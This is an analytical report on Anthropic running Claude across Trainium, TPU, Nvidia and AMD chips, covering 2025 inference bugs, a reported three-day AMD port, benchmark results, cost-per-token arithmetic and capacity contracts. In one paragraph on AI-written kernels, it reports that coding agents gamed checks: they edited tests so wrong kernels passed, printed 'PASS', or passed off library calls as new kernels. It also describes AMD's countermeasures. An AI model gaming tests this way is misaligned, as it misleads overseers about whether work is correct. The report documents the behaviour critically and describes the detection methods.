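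The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if one request went to the wrong server, the user's next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was less common on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September. It was still installing the fix on Bedrock when it published the explanation.

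The second fault affected only TPU servers. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

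The third fault, also on TPUs, had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU version occasionally dropped the most likely token at a setting that should always have picked it. The software calculated probabilities in bf16, but the XLA compiler had moved some operations to a 32-bit format, which the TPU's vector processor handles natively. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could give different results. As a simplified example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. The 32-bit format keeps these values distinct, but bf16 rounds both to about 0.4004. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.4005 and another compares it with the rounded value, the most likely token falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

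Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when it rewrote the code to handle the rounding properly. Its engineers didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a faster, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. On TPUs, this method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip handles together). Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

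Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. The company then switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It didn't disclose what share of requests either TPU fault affected.

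The faults took weeks to find, partly because each caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports were contradictory and didn't point to any one cause. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries changes on a small group of servers first, but these tests missed the problem because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

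Such faults are hard to detect with a benchmark, as rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a fault cuts this to 40% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by about a third of a percentage point, and engineers would need to ask each version about 250,000 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing. If it affects 16% of requests, about 700 questions would be enough. Tests on separate machines would miss a routing error however many questions they included, so Anthropic said it would start running quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

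The two TPU faults are better evidence than the routing error of how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators drew this lesson from the whole episode. But the routing error, the only fault whose reach Anthropic measured, sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration and could have happened with one kind of chip. Anthropic wrote that any change to its infrastructure "requires careful validation across all platforms and configurations", so each new chip family adds work to later changes as well as requiring the original port. On the other hand, a bug in the TPU compiler can't affect Claude on Trainium or Nvidia's GPUs, so using several families limited how far the two TPU faults could spread.

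AMD's software has had similar faults. Shan and colleagues found that before March 2026, some DeepSeek-R1 setups that split attention in a particular way across several MI355X servers scored close to zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without that split, the score was above 95%. In another case, a kernel read uninitialized memory, and the model produced fluent but wrong answers. AMD fixed both faults. In July, a smaller error remained. With exactly 64 simultaneous requests, the score fell to about 80%, compared with about 94% at other loads. Like Anthropic's TPU bug, this error depended on batch size, so tests at other loads would have missed it.

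### The three-day AMD port

Anthropic first described its work on AMD's chips at an AMD conference in July 2026. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, said one engineer had connected a rack of MI355X GPUs to Claude and told it to get the rack running, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. The team had expected a big project. The engineer left Claude working over the weekend and on Monday found a chart showing that the speed of Anthropic's leading model had kept rising, according to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*.

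Brown gave a similar account in November, in a presentation for IPO investors. He said that the model Claude Mythos had got Claude "running on AMD in just three days with basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). The time given on a slide was about three days, compared with the six to 12 months that the work had taken by traditional methods. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that, according to the slide, Claude had written or ported close to 100% of the kernels. The July and November accounts probably describe the same work, since three days is about the length of a long weekend.

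According to a footnote to the slide, the three days covered only the work of getting prompt processing to a useful level of performance on the MI355X, for one of the several models Anthropic serves. During prompt processing, the model reads the user's text and builds the working data it needs to answer. The three days did not cover the rest of inference, in which the model writes its answer token by token, or any training or later tuning.

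"Useful" could mean anything from just good enough for some jobs to nearly as fast as an Nvidia chip. The comparison with six to 12 months is also hard to interpret. 新浪网 says that supporting a new chip platform traditionally takes dozens of engineers months. If the longer period covered bringing up a whole service and the three days covered only one stage, the slide overstates the saving. Some of the coverage omits the claim's limits, but the summary in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) includes them.

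The omitted part of inference is difficult for a different reason: its speed depends more on memory than on arithmetic. It also includes repeated token selection, the step where both TPU faults of 2025 occurred. A successful port of prompt processing is therefore weak evidence that porting the rest would go as smoothly.

Prompt processing can still be useful by itself. Many large services now process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another. Engineers can choose the hardware for each stage separately, so AMD's chips might process prompts while another family generates the answers. The first set of machines has to send its working data to the second, which Shan and colleagues estimate at about 290 megabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens on DeepSeek-R1. At 341 gigabits per second, a rate that AMD reached between two MI355X servers, the transfer would take about 7 milliseconds.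 If the two sets used different chip families, engineers would also have to convert the data's format and layout, and the two families' rounding would have to agree closely enough.

Coding agents make prompt processing more important because they read far more than they write. In three months of coding-agent use at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan and colleagues work, the median request had 140,000 tokens of input and 396 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier requests, so a server with unlimited storage could reuse the working data for 99.2% of the input. At that rate, it would still have to process about 1,100 new tokens for a typical request, nearly three times as many as it writes.

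Another limit is that Anthropic did the work on an older generation of chip. According to AMD, Anthropic plans to start installing the MI450 series in the first half of 2027 under their agreement. Shan and colleagues say that the MI455X, a chip in that series, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels. It also runs 32 threads in lockstep instead of 64. In July they found that many of the most valuable functions in PyTorch's support for the new chip were missing or disabled. Anthropic may therefore have to redo much of the low-level work from the three-day port. This will be a small problem if Claude can repeat the work in days, which would also show that the method is more useful than the kernels it produced.

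### Kernels written by AI

Other engineers' experience makes Anthropic's account more believable. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get newly released models running on various chips. The agents started test runs, read the errors and proposed fixes, usually with some guidance. The team says a group of about two and a half engineers could not have worked so quickly three to six months earlier. They credit the agents' persistence more than their intelligence.

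AMD has built the same approach into its own tools. An agent called GEAK writes and tunes kernels, and a program called Hyperloom finds the slowest operations in a running service and assigns agents to work on them. In one case in GEAK's records, rewriting one kind of multiplication made a whole service on the MI355X 21.8% faster. But GEAK did not get the multiplications for experts past about 1.1 times their original speed. NAND Research reports that Hyperloom raised token throughput by 38% in an internal AMD demonstration. These are useful improvements to software that already worked, but they are much smaller than the reduction from months to days in Anthropic's slide.

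The agents also cheat, which makes some reported gains hard to trust. Some edited the tests so that a wrong kernel would pass, so AMD added a mode that discards such edits. Its tools also look for programs that just print "PASS" and for supposedly new kernels that call an existing library. In another case, AMD's own software mistakenly timed the old kernel instead of the agent's new one. So Mythos having written nearly all the kernels doesn't show that they were correct. Comparing Claude's outputs on AMD's chips with its outputs on a chip family Anthropic already uses, at many different loads, would provide stronger evidence.

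Testing also takes hardware, because each agent has to run its kernels on real chips and one engineer may direct dozens of agents at a time. Shan and colleagues say that a shortage of stable GPU clusters is the main complaint among AMD's engineers and is slowing the company's software development. Anthropic is also short of computing capacity, so it can't serve customers with the accelerators it is using to test a port.

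### Speed on AMD's and Nvidia's chips

Public benchmarks show how much a chip's speed depends on its software. SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark retests open models as engineers improve the programs that serve them. The throughput of AMD's MI355X on Kimi K2.5 rose 7.7-fold in 25 days in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. Anyone comparing the chips on 1 March would have found the MI355X about ten times slower than Nvidia's B200 and hardly usable.

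The gains on two other models were larger. Throughput per GPU on Qwen3.5 rose by up to 19 times between 20 February and 19 May, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro it rose 110.5 times in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Such a large multiple mostly reflects how slow the first version was. A model can run on a new chip and still be far slower than the chip allows.

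How AMD compares with Nvidia depends on the model and the system. Shan and colleagues found that by July, AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3. But on Kimi K2.5, AMD's MI355X was still 4.7 to 5.3 times slower than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, even after improvements in March. Most of the AMD setups used only four or eight GPUs in one server, while the Nvidia system could spread a model over a whole rack. AMD's comparable system, Helios, links 72 MI455X chips in a rack, so Anthropic's planned AMD machines may compare better than the ones it used for the port.

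SemiAnalysis is independent of the chip designers, although it has helped AMD fix its software. These results compare AMD's chips with Nvidia's on open models. They don't include Claude, Trainium or TPUs, and Anthropic's engineers have had years to tune Claude for Trainium and TPUs. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the four families for Anthropic's work.

### What a port costs per token

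A faster chip is a better buy only if its price isn't too high. If an accelerator costs *p* dollars an hour and produces *r* tokens a second, then the cost of a million tokens in dollars is

1,000,000*p* / (3,600*r*)

because an hour has 3,600 seconds. The following prices and speeds are illustrative. A chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second has a cost of about $0.83 per million tokens. One that costs $2 an hour and produces 800 has a cost of about $0.69. The second chip is 20% slower but a third cheaper, so it saves about $0.14 per million tokens.

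Now suppose the company must spend $20 million to port its model to the cheaper chip. It would recover the money after producing about 144 trillion tokens. One such chip, running constantly, would produce about 25 billion tokens a year. A company with 100 of them would need 57 years to break even, far longer than the chips would last, while a company with 100,000 would need about three weeks. This helps explain why Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought, according to 凤凰网, that using several chip families might not be worth the effort for smaller companies.

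For a large company, the time a port takes can matter more than its engineers' pay. In this example, 100,000 of the cheaper chips would save about $960,000 a day. If the port takes nine months and the company produces the same tokens on the more expensive chips in the meantime, the delay costs about $260 million, 13 times the cost of the port. A method that reliably cut a complete port from months to days would be worth much more to Anthropic than the salaries it saved.

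The saving also depends on the speed engineers reach. In this example, the cheaper chip saves money only if it produces more than 667 tokens a second. Early versions of a port can fall well short of their final speed. vLLM's developers raised the output of MiniMax M3 on the MI355X from 212 to 944 tokens a second per GPU by tuning the software and later splitting the model over two GPUs instead of four. The model was in the four-bit MXFP4 format throughout. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the speedup would cut the cost of a million output tokens from $2.62 to $0.59. A company that compared chips before these changes could easily have rejected the one that would later be cheaper.

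Idle time raises the cost per token, just as low speed does. If the cheaper chip in the first example has work only 80% of the time, its cost rises to $0.87 per million tokens, which is more than that of a $3 chip that is always busy. Users may also be unwilling to wait while a service collects enough requests to run at full speed. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, 2026) warns against choosing hardware by maximum throughput or cost alone.

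The spending also continues after the first $20 million, because Anthropic has to adapt its software for new models and new generations of chips, and test each change on every chip family it affects. If keeping the cheaper chip in use cost $20 million every year, the company in the example would have to run about 5,700 of those chips constantly to break even.

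## What announcements and suppliers' records show about capacity

Porting Claude to a new chip family is worthwhile only if Anthropic has enough of those chips to run it on. There are no published figures for each family's share of Anthropic's capacity, so the best substitutes are the capacity agreements that Anthropic and its suppliers have announced and outsiders' estimates of what is already running. AMD is a substantial supplier judging by the agreements, but its chips almost certainly made up by far the smallest share of the capacity running in December 2026.

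### Amazon and Project Rainier

Anthropic and Amazon have worked together closely since 2023. Their largest joint project is Rainier, which Anthropic described in October 2025 as a cluster of "hundreds of thousands of AI chips" in several American data centers. One of its main sites is a campus in Indiana. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and that its computing equipment could draw more than 600 megawatts. The group presumes that Anthropic is the campus's main or only user. It thinks a large Amazon site in Mississippi probably serves Anthropic too, based on an industry analyst's claim.

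Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 chip draws about 870 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so the million that Anthropic was using by April 2026 would need roughly 0.9 gigawatts. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, so Anthropic was probably using more than two-thirds of them. The two companies therefore depend on each other, since Amazon relies heavily on Anthropic to use the chips.

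The April 2026 agreement added as much as 5 gigawatts of capacity. It covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations, and includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe. Anthropic expected a large amount of Trainium2 capacity between April and June, and Trainium3 at scale later in the year. Amazon expected "significant Trainium3 capacity" in 2026. Some of it had evidently arrived by October, when Chen and Patel wrote that Anthropic was using Trainium3 for inference.

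Anthropic's wording left some doubt about how much new capacity would arrive in 2026. In April it promised "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year. If that total included the million chips already running, only about 0.1 gigawatts would be new. A few weeks later, Anthropic called the same amount "new capacity" in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, so it is probably in addition to those chips. Anthropic gave no dates for the other 4 gigawatts. Its spending commitment to Amazon runs for ten years, so some of that capacity could be years away.

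### Google and Broadcom

Anthropic had used TPUs for several years when it announced on 23 October 2025 that it planned to use up to one million of them. It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Both figures describe the same capacity. Google Cloud (2025) called this the largest expansion of Anthropic's TPU use to date. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, but neither company said how many of the million would be Ironwood chips.

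On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. It called the agreement its most significant computing commitment so far. DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) put the amount at roughly 3.5 gigawatts. In May, Anthropic described it as a 5-gigawatt agreement but did not explain the higher number.

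The 3.5 gigawatts may be only the part that Broadcom supplies. Alternatively, one figure may count the power reaching the computers and the other the power entering the buildings, but cooling and other losses would then have to add 43%, which is a lot for a large new site. The companies may also have enlarged the agreement in the meantime. None of this capacity was due before 2027.

Some of the TPUs that Anthropic leases through the financing vehicle were reportedly to go to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of Anthropic's finances from public reports. The additional TPU capacity that Anthropic expects from 2028 to 2031 is less firm. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic left it out of the table of commitments in the October version of the filing.

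### Nvidia's GPUs at Microsoft and SpaceX

Anthropic trained earlier models on Nvidia's GPUs but had no close engineering partnership with Nvidia until 18 November 2025. That day, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's future chips for Claude. Anthropic also agreed to buy computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, on Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, which combine Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs with its general-purpose processors.

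The size of the Microsoft agreement is unclear. Anthropic announced that it had committed to $30 billion of Azure capacity and to "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt", but later in the announcement it described its commitment as initially up to one gigawatt. The $30 billion might therefore pay for part of that gigawatt or for other machines. Anthropic gave no delivery dates.

SpaceX could deliver much faster because it had already built its data centers. In May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large AI site in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic expected to have more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that the site has H100, H200 and GB200 chips. Dividing 300 megawatts by 220,000 gives about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI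 estimates that, including the surrounding equipment, an H100 or H200 uses about 1.5 kilowatts and a GB200 about 2.1, so most of the chips at Colossus 1 are probably the older H100s and H200s.

In April, Anthropic admitted that rapid growth was hurting Claude's reliability at peak hours. On the day it announced the SpaceX agreement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on most paid plans and stopped lowering them at peak times for individual subscribers. Anthropic credited the SpaceX agreement and its other recent agreements for these changes, which may partly reflect capacity it expected rather than capacity it already had.

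Anthropic soon gained access to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site in Memphis, according to SpaceX's own IPO filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Capacity at the two sites was to increase through May and June, under agreements running to May 2029. Further deals followed until October, raising the possible total from about $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion, according to figures in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* and Forlini. Anthropic must have gained access to much more capacity, but if it paid higher short-term prices for some of it, capacity probably grew by a smaller proportion than the dollar total.

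In May, Anthropic also expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX, but the companies had not agreed on an amount or date.

### AMD

Before AMD or Anthropic announced it, SemiAnalysis worked out that Anthropic would buy AMD's chips from code that a senior director in AMD's AI business had published on GitHub. The Chinese financial journalist 赵 reported the finding in *Anthropic被曝测试AMD GPU，AI巨头正在系统性降低单一算力依赖*, probably on 20 July 2026.

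AMD and Anthropic confirmed the relationship on 22 July. SemiAnalysis had been right about it, but public code is poor evidence of whether, or how much, a customer is buying. According to 赵's headline, Anthropic was testing AMD's GPUs, but according to the article, it was buying them.

Under its agreement with AMD, Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs in AMD's Helios racks. AMD said deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027. In the summary above *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026), the first gigawatt is "due to arrive" by then. This is a stronger claim, because a few racks installed in June 2027 would meet AMD's schedule but provide far less than a gigawatt. AMD gave no date for the second gigawatt and named no sites.

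That schedule is fairly tight. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. The first half of 2027 ends just over 11 months after the announcement, though the companies may have started preparing well before July. AMD (2026) said on 23 July that Helios was already in production, so Anthropic isn't waiting for AMD to finish designing the racks. But as of 2 November, Anthropic's commitment was still conditional.

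AMD also confirmed in July that Anthropic was already using the older MI355X, but didn't say how many chips or whether they were being used to serve customers.

### Capacity in use and capacity promised

The table separates the main agreements by how far along they are. Their gigawatt figures are only roughly comparable.

| Chip family | Seller | Gigawatts | Chip generation | Delivery | Status in December 2026 |
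|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Amazon, earlier capacity | About 0.9 (estimate) | Trainium2 | Running by April 2026 | In use |
| Trainium | Amazon, April 2026 agreement | Up to 5 | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Nearly 1 GW by end of 2026; no dates for the rest | Partly in use; amount undisclosed |
| TPU | Google, October 2025 expansion | Well over 1 | Not specified | During 2026 | Probably in use in part; amount undisclosed |
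| TPU | Google and Broadcom, April 2026 agreement | 3.5 or 5 | "Next-generation" | From 2027 | Promised |
| Nvidia GPU | Microsoft | Up to 1 | Grace Blackwell, Vera Rubin | No dates announced | Amount in use undisclosed |
| Nvidia GPU | SpaceX, Colossus 1 | More than 0.3 | H100, H200, GB200 | May 2026 | In use |
| Nvidia GPU | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | Anthropic's share undisclosed | B200, B300 (estimate) | From mid-2026 | In use; amount undisclosed |
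| AMD GPU | Seller undisclosed | Undisclosed | MI355X | Before July 2026 | In use; probably small |
| AMD GPU | AMD | Up to 2 | MI450 series | Starting in first half of 2027 | Promised, with conditions |

Anthropic's accounts show that on 30 June 2026 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the owner makes the property or equipment available, so Anthropic couldn't yet use what these leases covered. They are due to start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic said its first dedicated data center under the Anthropic Direct plan began operating in 2026.

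The most useful outside estimate of capacity in use is from Epoch AI, which estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.9. The central figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, sent to its investors in April 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI at 1.9. OpenAI was arguing that it had a lasting advantage in computing, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity.

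Spending figures suggest an error in the other direction. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power capacity at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Trainium and TPU capacity than OpenAI did for Nvidia's, which could explain part of the difference. It allows for a wide margin of error.

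Epoch AI attributes about 52% of the 1.4 gigawatts to Trainium2, with a range of 35% to 70%, and the rest to TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Based on rated speeds, it calculates that Trainium2 does about a quarter less computing per megawatt than the other chips, so Trainium's share of computing capacity was nearer 46%.

These estimates roughly show how concentrated Anthropic's supply was. If Trainium accounted for 52% of the power and the other two families split the rest evenly, the effective number of chip families was about 2.6. If one family accounted for nearly all the rest, it was about 2.0. AMD doesn't affect either figure because Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 includes no AMD chips.

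The mix changed in 2026. If Amazon and Google delivered on time, they added about 2 gigawatts between them, and Colossus 1 added another 0.3. Anthropic would then have ended the year with at least 3.7 gigawatts, not counting Microsoft and Colossus 2. A hundred megawatts of AMD's MI355X GPUs, or roughly 50,000 chips, would be less than 3% of that total, and the three-day port described in July involved a single rack.

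Measured by capacity, Anthropic was still running Claude on three chip families in December 2026, with a fourth, AMD's, in early use. AMD's share of the promised capacity is much larger than its share of the capacity in use. The agreements in the table total about 14 gigawatts if every seller delivers the maximum, and AMD's 2 gigawatts are about a seventh of that. The true share would be lower because the total excludes Colossus 2 and smaller sellers such as Lambda and Nscale.

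### Evidence from construction

Satellite pictures can show whether a data center is big enough for the machines its owner says it contains. Almost all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how much computing can happen inside. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove. At Colossus 2, for example, 121 chillers stood beside the building in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.7 megawatts each.

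Epoch AI has followed the site since workers began clearing land there in February 2025. It estimates that the computing equipment could draw 239 megawatts by October 2025, 490 by early April 2026 and 946 by mid-June, around the time Anthropic started using the site. It expects a third building to bring the total to about 1,530 megawatts by late February 2027.

The 946-megawatt estimate depends partly on figures SpaceX reported. SpaceX's IPO filing gives 210, 220 and more than 400 megawatts for three groups of GPUs, or about 830 in total. Epoch AI typically adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 946. Epoch AI's estimates from the site itself are somewhat lower, with enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generating equipment for about 900. The physical evidence therefore supports SpaceX's figures to within about 10%. It also shows that the last group,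 which SpaceX had described as its next phase of expansion, had the power and cooling it needed by June.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, put the whole company's "nameplate" computing capacity at 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.0 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bavto (2026). Colossus 1's capacity and Epoch AI's April estimate for Colossus 2 total only about 0.8 gigawatts. Johnsen may have included cooling or other sites.

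Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there in May. Pictures of the outside of the building can't show who is using the computers, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how the three divide the site. If Anthropic had a third, it would have about 315 megawatts, roughly as much as at Colossus 1. Outsiders can't make even this kind of check for AMD's 2 gigawatts until the companies say where the racks will go.

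### What the partners' filings confirm

Many of Anthropic's partners also file reports with the SEC, so their filings can support or contradict Anthropic's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the 10 November version of the prospectus with everything those partners had filed in 2026. The newsletter found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four cases, those of Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

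Companies tend to name a customer when it is large enough to matter to their own investors, which may explain the low number. Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each supply commitment by the supplier's revenue. The result was 39% or more for SpaceX, Broadcom, Akamai and Nscale, and all four named Anthropic. It was 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 2.1% for Microsoft, and neither named Anthropic. Amazon was the exception, since it named Anthropic although its result was only 1.5%. Alphabet's and Microsoft's omission of Anthropic is therefore weak evidence against their agreements with it, which both companies have announced elsewhere.

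The same goes for AMD, which is not among the four but described its agreement in detail in a press release. Cape Fear Advisors looked only at SEC filings. Even where both sides name each other, this confirms only that they have a contract, not how many chips are running.

The comparison did reveal two suppliers that readers of the prospectus would miss. Akamai, best known for speeding up website delivery, disclosed a seven-year agreement with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic doesn't name Akamai in the prospectus. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia's GPUs, mentioned Anthropic only in press releases and an investor presentation. Epoch AI also lists CoreWeave among the companies that began supplying Anthropic in 2026. With these two, Anthropic has at least ten suppliers of chips or computing capacity.

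## What the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay

When its shares began trading, Anthropic had committed to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and the sites and power for it. It owes much of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. This reduces what Anthropic can save by running Claude on four chip families, because it still owes Amazon for the capacity after moving a job off Amazon's chips. Most of the large suppliers also own shares in Anthropic or have agreed to lend it money.

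### The main agreements

The table's commitment figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD come from the 17 November version of the filing, as compiled by Souissi (2026) in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir*. The figures for SpaceXAI and the further TPU capacity come from the 26 October version, which Zinner (2026) describes in detail in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

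| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the commitment can end or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud contract | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only through a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only through a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or block by block for undelivered capacity |
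| Broadcom, equipment lease | $161.2 billion | Probably about five years for each set of chips | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | $125 to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, deployment and price |
| AMD | More than $20 billion (estimate) | From 2027 | Depends on terms not yet settled on 2 November |

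The three cloud contracts are the most rigid. Anthropic owes the minimums "regardless of actual usage", even if demand for Claude falls. If it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the seller seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

Microsoft's contract is a little looser because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This right could be useful, given the delays in Microsoft's rented GPU capacity. The minimum has grown from the $30 billion that Microsoft and Anthropic announced in November 2025 to $44.9 billion in the filing on 26 October and 2 November 2026, and to $47.2 billion by 17 November.

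The $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI is a maximum. Anthropic expected all the capacity to be available in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. The initial periods of the two agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on both as early as possible, the second would end around the end of June. December through June at the full rate would cost about $22 billion, but Anthropic would pay less because the first agreement would end sooner. Anthropic can therefore avoid most of the $120.5 billion, but SpaceX can also give notice and use the machines for its own models.

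Anthropic owes Broadcom more than any other supplier, under an equipment lease for TPUs. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A site with a 20-year power agreement would go through about four sets of chips, and Anthropic could choose a different family each time if it pays for the changes to the building.

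The further TPU capacity is less certain than the rest. Google and other companies will supply it, and Anthropic gives a range of $125 billion to $150 billion because the price, the amount delivered and some conditions on deployment are still open. The figure for AMD is an outside estimate.

### What a minimum does to the choice of chips

Anthropic's contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion over its life. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of capacity in that time, it would owe Amazon about $20 billion more, before any adjustments.

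Now suppose Anthropic moves a further $10 billion of that work to AMD's chips, which can do it for $8 billion. The move would save $2 billion if there were no minimum. Under the minimum, however, Anthropic's shortfall payment rises to $30 billion as its use of Amazon's capacity falls to $80 billion. Amazon still receives $110 billion, so Anthropic's total spending rises by the $8 billion it pays AMD. Moving work off Amazon's machines can save Anthropic money only when its use of them exceeds the minimum.

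Until then, an extra hour on a Trainium chip costs Anthropic nothing. The same is true of TPUs under the Google contract and of any machine on a fixed lease. When this applies to several chip families, their hourly prices are a poor guide to where a job should run, and the software should send each job wherever it is most useful. Price matters when Anthropic signs a contract, renews one or rents at short notice. If Anthropic uses its four chip families to bargain, it has to do so mainly in those negotiations.

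The Amazon minimum probably isn't a burden yet. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and spreading the commitment evenly, as Sean does, gives only $11.0 billion a year. The minimum could become a burden if demand for Claude fell, or if another designer's chips became so much better than Trainium that Anthropic wanted to switch. Even then, the contract commits Anthropic to Amazon more than to any particular chip, because it covers several generations of Trainium as well as Graviton.

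### Why the published totals differ

Between late October and mid-November, journalists published totals for Anthropic's commitments that differed by more than $300 billion. New contracts explain some of the difference, but most of it arises because the totals include different things.

In *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab*, published on 21 October, Li (2026) cited a figure from the draft prospectus of up to $750 billion in compute commitments. Li called these commitments "potential", so the figure probably includes sums that Anthropic might never have to pay.

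The public filing five days later left the total blank. Journalists could add up the agreements it described, but the result depended on which ones they included. In that version, the minimums for the three cloud companies and the SpaceXAI ceiling came to $389.9 billion. Adding the further TPU capacity brought the sum to between $514.9 billion and $539.9 billion. Forlini's headline figure of up to $567 billion is higher, so it must include something else, perhaps a smaller supplier or part of the Broadcom lease. Another total that circulated, $518 billion, falls within the range. A third, about $800 billion, is too round to match to any particular set of contracts.

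Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. According to Rijo, it covers purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic signed by 30 September or afterwards, "substantially all" of them for computing and infrastructure. The total is larger than the October sums mainly because it includes leases, buildings, power and smaller suppliers.

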